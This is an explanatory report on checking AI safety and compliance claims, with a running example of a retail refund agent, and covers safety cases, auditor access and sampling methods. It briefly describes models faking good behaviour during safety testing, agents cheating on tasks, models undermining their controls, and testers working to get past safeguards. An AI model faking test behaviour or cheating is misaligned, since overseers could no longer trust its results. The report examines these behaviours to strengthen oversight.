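2. **Argument.** The monthly loss can't exceed the number of attempts × the share that succeed × the largest possible refund. With at most 2,000 attempts, a 2% success rate and a $100 cap, that is $4,000.
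3. **Evidence.** Fraud records show no month with more than 2,000 attempts. In 600 test attacks on the whole system, the message filter stopped 589 and staff approved 5 of the other 11, so the true success rate is probably below 1.8%. The payment provider rejects any refund from the agent above $100.
4. **Reasons it might be wrong.** Attackers may find a better method, a big sale may attract more of them, or somebody may raise the cap.

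The last step shows that the retailer should monitor the number of attempts, because at 2,500 a month the calculated limit reaches $5,000 and the claim no longer follows. The argument also depends on the cap, since without it a single refund for furniture could cost $8,000, yet the coverage percentage counts the cap as just one requirement in 20.

### From test results to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers a much harder case. A hypothetical developer offers an AI assistant that could help inexperienced people cause large-scale harm, and must show that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold.

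The developer first hires testers to seek harmful help from the assistant despite the safeguards, and records how long they need. It then estimates the expected yearly harm in three situations: with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. In each situation,

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where

- a is the expected number of attempts per year;
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt;
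- p(t) is the chance that somebody who invests time t succeeds;
- f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest.

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The test results enter through p(t). If getting past the safeguards takes two extra months, people need two more months to reach the same chance of success, and some will give up first. The figure that matters is what Clymer and colleagues call uplift, the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

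In a simplified example with invented numbers, the safeguards slow people down. Work that would take one month with the unprotected assistant takes three months with the protected one, and work that would take three months takes six.

| Time invested | Share of people | Success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
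| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 months | 10% | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| **Average** | | **0.8%** | **7.2%** | **1.6%** |

With 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the expected yearly harm is $8 million without the assistant, $72 million with the unprotected assistant and $16 million with the protected one. The unprotected assistant would therefore add $64 million a year, and the protected one would add $8 million. If the threshold for added harm is $10 million a year, the developer can release the protected assistant. But with 13 attempts a year, the protected assistant would add $10.4 million and exceed the threshold.

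Safeguards can also fail after release, so the developer keeps testing and promises to fix a dangerous weakness within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so one month was fast enough. They acknowledge that this argument would be hard to make for harms that take only a few days.

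They also call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They list only expert assessment as evidence for some important claims, including the claim that the test requests resemble real ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise treats the inference from hard-to-bypass safeguards to low overall risk as needing more research.

Another piece of evidence in the case has weakened. The developer argues that models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. A year later, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) listed models' awareness of being tested among the reasons that testing only the finished model isn't enough. The case's format lets a reader trace which claims depend on that evidence, whereas a tick beside "safety testing completed" wouldn't show that its basis had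 weakened.

### Assurance levels

Two assessors can both report that they found no serious problem, even if one spent three weeks with the product and the other a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference visible in audits of companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can use | Main limit |
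|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its programming interface, and some internal documents | Takes the company largely at its word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal records, samples of logs, staff interviews, and the model with its safeguards removed | Can miss problems outside the sample and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions | Very sophisticated deception may remain |
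| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Not yet feasible, like AAL-3, when the paper appeared in January 2026 |

An assurance level describes how much confidence a conclusion deserves, whatever the conclusion is, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. The wording of a conclusion also changes with the level. In one example for AAL-1, auditors with three weeks of access find no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. In an example for AAL-2, auditors repeat the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its release rules.

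Independence requirements also get stricter. At AAL-1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest. At AAL-2, they should also wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and avoid depending on one client for their income. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand, but the levels are useful whoever does the assessments.

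### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

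METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, so readers know how much they have to rely on METR's word.

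The access still produced a useful disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they think those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the company's self-assessment would not have known that.

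METR had reviewed another part of the same report under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness, because a review contains little to redact when the assessor has seen little confidential material.

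Critics also doubt METR's independence. Before the October terms appeared, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and compares this unfavourably with the rules for financial auditors. The objection about authority is hard to answer while companies take part voluntarily. However, revocable authority limits METR's power to change what Anthropic does more than it weakens METR's findings.

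OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ by assessor.

| Assessor | What it examines | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them | Can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
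| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI won't confirm something its staff said, Apollo can tell readers so.

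Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment. It will report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its staff will see at least one internal-only model, but the public won't learn what they find. This gap is significant because OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

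OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

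METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. Transluce's pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit but includes some material they expect only at AAL-2, such as documentation for safety cases. "Independently assessed" could describe both, so a buyer should ask what the assessor saw, for how long, and what the assessor couldn't publish.

### Measuring behaviour directly

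An assessor can also measure how often a system misbehaves. For example, a testing firm could run three agents through 25 scenarios and record how often each one cheats on its task.

| Agent | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | First company | 1% |
| Agent B | Second company | 8% |
| Agent C | Second company | 60% |

Agents B and C would probably get the same mark on a requirement such as "the developer has a policy on testing agents for misconduct", because they share a developer, yet C cheated more than seven times as often as B. A buyer can also use the cheating rates to estimate consequences. With 10,000 similar tasks a month, agent A would cheat on about 100 and agent C on about 6,000.

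However, the average can hide a concentrated problem. With equal numbers of runs in each scenario, an agent that cheated in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 1%. If the retailer's refunds resembled that one scenario, the relevant figure would be 25%. The rate gives a harmless shortcut the same weight as an expensive fraud, and includes only detected cheating. An agent that never cheats might still leak customer data or accept a customer's false claim.

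### Evidence recorded during training

Much compliance evidence is out of date by the time an auditor asks for it. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records evidence while a model trains. A compliance officer writes each requirement as a measurement with a threshold, and the software checks it. A failed check can produce a log entry, send a warning or stop training.

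The records are written in OSCAL, a NIST format that US cloud-security programmes already use, with 16 added fields for AI. One field holds the reason for the threshold, and others link a check to the risk it addresses and to the company's policy. The software also takes digital fingerprints of the data and the finished model, so an auditor can confirm which version the evidence describes.

In a test on a credit-scoring model, four of five checks passed.

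| Check | Result | Required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between outcomes in the data | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Ratio between the sexes in the data | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Ratio between age groups in the data | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Difference between the sexes in the model's decisions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

A summary would report 80% coverage and hide a large disparity between age groups. The detailed record shows the failure and its size, and the software opened a repair item for it. The record also lets readers question the marks. For example, the threshold for age is much more lenient than the one for sex. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also give the ratio between the sexes as 0.787 in a breakdown by group, which would fail the 0.80 threshold. That figure may come from a different part of the data, but an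 auditor would want to know which figure is right.

Cilla Ugarte works for the company that makes the software. The approach suits requirements that a program can calculate, and the version they tested stops at the point of sale. For the refund agent, it could record the message filter's accuracy for each new version, but it couldn't establish whether staff read the requests they approve.

### The view that AI has no security meter

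Some specialists doubt that any figure can measure the security of an AI system as a whole. In *On AI Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends a report from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, co-founded by the software-security expert Gary McGraw. According to the report's summary, "we still don't get a security meter for AI".

The argument is that security depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so no test of one component can measure it. McGraw told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the AI is. A model that excels at finding flaws in code might still issue refunds to anyone who asks. *No Security Meter for AI* (Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, 2026) adds that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it. It cites UC Berkeley research that found eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited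 for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

The report instead recommends good assurance processes and points to the Building Security In Maturity Model, which records companies' security activities. Companies can count those activities too, so this could easily lead back to a coverage percentage. The objection to a single meter is still convincing, but it allows narrower measurements, such as the share of wrongful refunds that get past the approval step, provided nobody presents them as the security of the whole agent.

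### Objections to evidence-based assurance

Safety cases can turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to discover its design flaws. The people responsible had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The task was still signed off, so a customer who checked only whether the Nimrod had a safety case would have found that it did, despite the unresolved hazards.

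The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommends looking for ways it could be unsafe. A retailer that has already announced its refund agent, for example, has a reason to stop testing once the results look acceptable.

Neither problem is unique to safety cases, since people who fill in checklists also hope for a particular answer. Haddon-Cave proposed shorter documents called "risk cases" rather than abandoning safety cases. The retailer can also pay somebody to defeat the argument. In Clymer and colleagues' example, testers earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and must own no shares in the company. This helps only if the retailer accepts that a successful attack can delay the launch.

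A precise estimate may rest on little evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing for loss of control of AI puts "the cart before the horse". Researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, and companies seldom make claims specific enough for an outsider to verify. This is a serious limit for the most advanced models, and no assurance level removes it. It matters much less for refund fraud, where the retailer can compare its predictions with its losses every month. Where good data don't exist, a range with stated assumptions is more honest than a single number, and sometimes assessors can honestly say only that the risk is unknown.

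Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. The retailer could state that its result holds for one model version, a $100 cap and the current approval screen. If the supplier updated the model, the retailer would have to repeat the 600 attacks before relying on the result again. Automating the attacks would make this practical, though testing the human approvers would still take staff time.

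Finally, results from different assessors are hard to compare because the assessors use different tests and work under different terms. Coverage percentages have the same problem. Shared tests partly solve it by running every system through the same scenarios. For embedded assessments, Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a published standard, AEF-1. If other assessors did the same, readers could at least see whether two reports were based on similar access.

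## How a reviewer can detect an inflated coverage claim

Few reviewers get the access METR has at Anthropic. A customer more often gets a percentage, perhaps a mapping, and two weeks to decide. It makes sense to start with checks that need only documents, because they take little effort and show which claims to test if the supplier later gives access to its systems. A doubtful result doesn't prove that a claim is false, but it gives the reviewer a specific question to ask.

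### Checks that need only documents

| Check | What to ask for | What to compute | What should raise doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the denominator | The catalogue's edition and level, and a reason for each exclusion | Satisfied ÷ everything that really applies | Requirements that vanish without a reason |
| Recount partial items as zero | The mark for every row | Fully satisfied ÷ applicable | A large drop |
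| Count distinct controls and evidence | The full mapping | Claims ÷ distinct pieces of evidence | Many claims for each piece |
| Apply the removal test | The same mapping | Rows left empty without the most-used item | Many empty rows, or none because every row also cites something weak |
| Compare versions | Earlier mappings and release notes | Marks that changed | Better marks for an unchanged product |
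| Look for repeated wording | The written reason for each mark | Share of reasons that match another row's | One text for requirements that differ |
| Look for bunching | The measurements behind the passes | Share of results just inside the limit | A cluster there |
| Look for exceptions | Failures, waivers and unknowns | How many there are | None |

For the first check, the reviewer should start from the published catalogue, because the supplier's list of exclusions won't include requirements it dropped silently. Suppose a catalogue has 100 requirements, and a supplier claims to satisfy 72 of 80 applicable ones (90%) and lists 12 exclusions. That leaves eight requirements unaccounted for. If those eight and four of the exclusions do apply, coverage is 72 of 92, or 78%.

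Counting partial items as zero gives a deliberately harsh figure, so it's best to report it beside the supplier's own. Repeated wording and heavily used evidence can be legitimate, so the reviewer needs to read a few of the matching rows to check whether the requirements are the same. Web archives often hold older versions of a claim that the reviewer can compare with the current one. Three of Microsoft's ratings fell from "covered" to "partial" between two mappings, a change that a reader would notice only by comparing them.

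A coverage claim with no exceptions is suspicious because even a good supplier is unlikely to meet every requirement on a long list. If it has a 97% chance of meeting each of 100 requirements, and the chances are independent, it will meet all 100 only about 5% of the time. A log with no exceptions is suspicious too. If staff reviewed 3,000 refunds in a year and refused none, the customers may have been unusually honest, but the staff may also have approved everything without looking.

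When a requirement sets a numerical limit, results bunched just within that limit are a useful sign of an inflated claim. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied auditors who measured pollution at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. When independent engineers measured the same factories again, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

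The second set of measurements was essential because results can bunch just past a limit without any misreporting. A factory may spend just enough on filters to meet the limit, and an AI developer may stop improving a model once it passes. A reviewer can therefore use a cluster of accuracy scores at 0.71, where the requirement is 0.70, to choose which measurements to repeat.

### Draw a sample and test it again

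With access to the supplier's systems and staff, the reviewer can retest a random sample of the claims. If a supplier makes N claims, K of them are false, and the reviewer tests n, then

chance of finding at least one false claim = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every claim in the sample is true. With 10 false claims among 100, a sample of 20 finds at least one about 90% of the time.

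| False claims among 100 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 20 | Sample of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 36% | 64% |
| 5 | 42% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 | 67% | 90% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that retesting a false claim always exposes it. If retesting exposes only 70% of the false claims checked, the 90% figure falls to about 79%.

The reviewer can use the same sample to estimate how many claims are false. If 3 of the 20 fail, the best estimate is 15 of the 100, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 35. If the supplier claimed to satisfy 100 of 120 requirements (83%), its actual coverage is then probably about 71%, with an interval of 54% to 79%. Even a sample of 20 with no failures is compatible with up to 12 false claims, so a sample this small can't confirm a precise coverage figure, though it can expose a badly inflated one.

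The reviewer should test a larger share of the high-risk claims, because missing a false one does more harm. Suppose only one of the 100 claims is false, and it concerns the approval step for refunds. A random sample of 20 claims has a 20% chance of including it. If ten of the claims concern moving money, the reviewer could instead test all ten and a random ten of the other 90. This also takes 20 tests, but it is certain to include the false claim.

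Uneven sampling needs a correction when the reviewer estimates the total:

estimated false claims = 10 × (share false among the money claims) + 90 × (share false among the others tested)

If three of the ten money claims fail, and one of ten sampled from the other 90 fails, the estimate is 3 + 9 = 12 failures among the 100 claims. Scaling up the combined result of 4 failures in 20 tests would give 20, which is too high because the reviewer tested a larger share of the riskier group, where failures were more common.

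The supplier should finalize its list of claims before the reviewer draws the sample, and should learn which claims the reviewer chose as late as practical. It shouldn't be able to replace a sampled claim that is hard to support with another. If it can't produce evidence for a sampled claim, the reviewer records that claim as unsupported.

For the retest, NIST's guide to assessing security controls (SP 800-53A) describes three methods: examine, interview and test. To *examine* the refund agent's approval step, a reviewer would read its settings and compare a month of approvals with the payment provider's records. For the *interview*, the reviewer would ask the staff who approve refunds what they look at, and ask engineers whether a refund can ever skip the queue. To *test* the step, the reviewer would request refunds that aren't owed and check whether any are paid.

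Document reviews, interviews and tests find different faults. In an interview, an engineer may mention a second route to the payment provider that no document records. A test may show that staff approve almost anything, even if they describe their duties perfectly in an interview. Some requirements, such as having a named person in charge, need only a document and a conversation. But a reviewer who confirmed the approval step from documents alone would mostly be repeating the original self-assessment.

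### Break a control on purpose

If the supplier provides a copy of its system for testing, the reviewer can disable a control and see whether the evidence changes. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they deliberately add small errors to a program and run its tests. If the tests still pass, they can't detect that kind of error.

For the refund agent, the reviewer might switch off the approval queue, load an empty policy file, replace the identity check with one that accepts everybody, or delete a day of logs. The result is a detection rate:

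detection rate = planted faults that change the evidence ÷ all planted faults

If the supplier's compliance dashboard notices 4 of 10 faults, its green marks are weak evidence that the controls are running.

The reviewer should also watch what happens to a set of planted fraudulent refunds, because the evidence and the protection can change separately.

| With the control switched off | The evidence changes | The evidence stays the same |
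|---|---|---|
| More bad refunds get through | The control matters, and the evidence tracks it | The control matters, but it could fail without anyone knowing |
| No more get through | Another control covers for it, or it did nothing | Neither the control nor its evidence has shown any value |

The top right result is the most worrying because the retailer would be relying on a control whose failure nobody would see. The bottom row needs careful reading, since a message filter may look useless only because the approvers catch everything it misses. The filter would matter a great deal if they were overworked.

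A reviewer who plants faults in a test copy of the system finds only the kinds of fault they think of planting. The copy may also differ from the live system, so the reviewer should compare the settings of the two first.

### Independence, payment and repeat checks

A good procedure achieves little if the reviewer gains from not using it. The factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, the rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years and barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, when Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' readings with independent measurements, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a pollutant was within its limit.

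They then ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on 473 factories, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new arrangement. It changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
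- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The factories also cut their pollution, the dirtiest ones most of all, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at once also reported higher pollution under the new one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than the choice of auditors, caused the difference.

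The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the factories received them all together. Some false reporting also continued under the new arrangement, where 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements. A pollution reading may also be easier to repeat than a judgement that an AI system has "adequate" human oversight. But the main features would transfer well to AI assessments. A group of customers could pay into a common fund, let someone else choose the assessor, and pay a second assessor to repeat one test in five.

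An easy check is to ask what an AI assessment cost and how many days it took, then compare the answers with the number of tests in the report. In Gujarat, factories under the old arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a full audit cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study. Many auditors couldn't have taken all the measurements for the fee they received.

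A public authority can also review too leniently, even without a client to please. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. The State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

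In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt explain that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting. The department declined to commit to investigating them fully, and nobody has established how many were real violations. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none.

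The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it relied mostly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer in question. When complaints often fail to reach the department, a low number of them is weak evidence that employers are following the law. An AI supplier's claim of "no reported incidents" is similarly weak if reports don't get through, so a reviewer can file a test report and see whether it reaches anyone. The department has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part.

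### AI agents as reviewers

Retesting claims takes a lot of staff time, so reviewers may want to give the work to AI agents. The Apache Software Foundation's *ASVS Security Audit Pipeline*, for example, uses Claude models to check a project's source code against ASVS, OWASP's standard for web applications, taking the requirements one at a time or in small groups. A model then compares the findings with the project's own security policies and drops any that the policies explain. The pipeline records a reason for every dropped finding and queues the less certain ones for people to check.

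Those policies affect the result in the same way as exclusions. The Airflow project, which makes software for scheduling data-processing jobs, supplied four policy files that apply to 19 requirements. One file makes whoever installs the software responsible for ten of them, such as those on encrypted connections and traffic limits. This is reasonable for Apache, which doesn't run its users' servers. But a company that installs Airflow has to meet those ten requirements itself and can't rely on the filtered report.

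A reviewer should also check which version of a report the supplier is quoting. To avoid helping attackers, the pipeline can remove critical findings from the public version and reset their count to zero, normally with a notice of how many it removed. A supplier that copied only the table, without the notice, would appear to have no critical findings. Since the pipeline reads source code, it also can't show how the live system is configured.

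Studies of how accurately models judge compliance from documents have had mixed results. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) tested a team of AI agents on the records of a fictional company, for which experts had already judged compliance with 3,497 German security requirements. The best model got 32% right. Marking every requirement "yes" would have scored 82%, because the company met most of them. The model answered "no" 1,634 times, while the experts did so 97 times. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could find relevant passages but couldn't tell a mention of a control from proof that it was in place.

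Other models score compliance too high. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to score 120 invented excerpts of technical documentation for compliance with the EU AI Act, on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model came within one point of the legal experts' median score on all but seven excerpts. The weakest gave higher scores than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and lower scores on only 2%. In *ReCon* (2026), the best of eight small models reached 75% balanced accuracy on 93 security controls, where guessing would give 50%. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) reports that models agreed on 91% of judgements about how modular a workflow was, but on only 55% of judgements about its security.

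An AI reviewer may also repeat someone else's written conclusion. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this with a simulated supply chain in which six agents each completed a step and filed a report. Arslan planted a fault at one of five steps and asked an AI auditor to find it. In one set of runs, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it 4% of the time from the agents' reports and 60% of the time from the original documents. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

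Arslan then deleted only the clause in which each agent named a suspect, leaving its observations. Accuracy rose by 41 percentage points when the agents had been wrong, but fell by 15 points when they had been right. On those figures, hiding the conclusions helps if they are wrong more than about 26% of the time. A reviewer who suspects that many of a supplier's marks are false should therefore give the AI the evidence without the marks. Telling the AI to ignore the marks may not be enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which AI code reviewers found fewer flaws after receiving false assurances, and instructions didn't reliably restore their performance.

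Agents do much better when they carry out a precisely described test. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, asked three agents to follow written instructions to code and run four checks, including simulated attacks, on medical prediction models. Two of them produced correct results in all 18 of their runs, for about $8 and $12 in total. The third succeeded in 11. The instructions came from Eniolade's own scoring system, so the results show that the agents followed the procedure accurately but don't show whether the procedure measures security well.

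Most of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the error rates they found are probably out of date. A reviewer can measure the current rate by mixing known true and known false claims into the batch. For now, AI agents are best used to run specified tests, recount mappings and locate evidence, while a person decides the high-risk claims.

### What can still defeat a review

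A supplier may refuse to show evidence because it is confidential, and sometimes this is justified, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests vetted assessors, several levels of disclosure and strict data-handling rules, so that suppliers can't use trade secrets to block a review. If the supplier still refuses, the reviewer should report the claim as unverified and say how many other claims are unverified for the same reason.

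A supplier can also prepare for the review. Factories in Gujarat knew when their auditors would arrive, so they could have run their pollution-control equipment properly just for that day. An AI supplier might put its best staff on the approval queue for a week or turn on a stricter filter. Unannounced tests help, as does checking records from randomly chosen past dates. Staff who know what the supplier has hidden may be the best source, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues write that auditing depends partly on strong protection for whistleblowers.

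People can disagree in good faith about whether a system meets a requirement. The legal experts in the study by Marino and colleagues agreed only moderately, at 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For one credit-scoring system, one expert gave the lowest possible score for compliance and the other two gave the highest. If a claim fails only on the reviewer's reading of the requirement, it's fairer to call it disputed than false. With three false and two disputed claims in a sample of 20, the reviewer would report that between 15% and 25% of the sample failed, and quote the disputed wording.

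Gekker and colleagues reported in July 2026, after interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, that there are no agreed procedures for auditing the security of AI. Reliable tools don't yet exist for testing many AI-specific attacks. The researchers want protocols that test what organisations have implemented as well as what they have documented. They also want research on whether such protocols find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations with good scores have fewer incidents. Some of them disclose that they work for a company that sells these assessments. Until that research is done, two competent reviewers could follow different steps and reach different figures, so each should publish the steps along with the result.

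### A worked review of a 95% claim

Suppose a supplier offers the retailer a new refund agent and claims that it satisfies 114 of the 120 applicable requirements, which is 95% coverage. The catalogue has 140 requirements, but the supplier excluded 20 as not applicable.

| Step | What the reviewer finds | Claims that survive | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's claim | 20 exclusions | 114 of 120 | 95% |
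| Rebuild the denominator | 8 of the exclusions do apply | 114 of 128 | 89% |
| Count partial items as zero | 18 items are partial | 96 of 128 | 75% |
| Apply the removal test | 10 claims rest only on a general policy, but need a working control | 86 of 128 | 67% |
| Retest a sample | About 18 more claims are probably false | 68 of 128 | 53% |

Finally, the reviewer tests all 12 high-risk claims among the 86 and a random 15 of the other 74. Three claims fail in each tested group, so the reviewer estimates that 3 + 74 × 3/15, or about 18, of the 86 claims are false. Because the random sample is small, the 95% confidence range for coverage is 39% to 61%.

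Some of the 28 claims that dropped out before sampling may describe useful controls, so 53% is only the share that the reviewer could support. The reviewer also switches off the approval step in a test copy, and the supplier's dashboard still shows 95%.

The three high-risk failures matter more than any of the percentages. Large refunds can skip the approval queue, the stop switch takes 40 minutes to work, and the payment tool accepts updates from anyone. The retailer decides not to connect the agent to customers' cards until the supplier repairs all three and the reviewer tests the repairs. These repairs will raise coverage by only about two percentage points.
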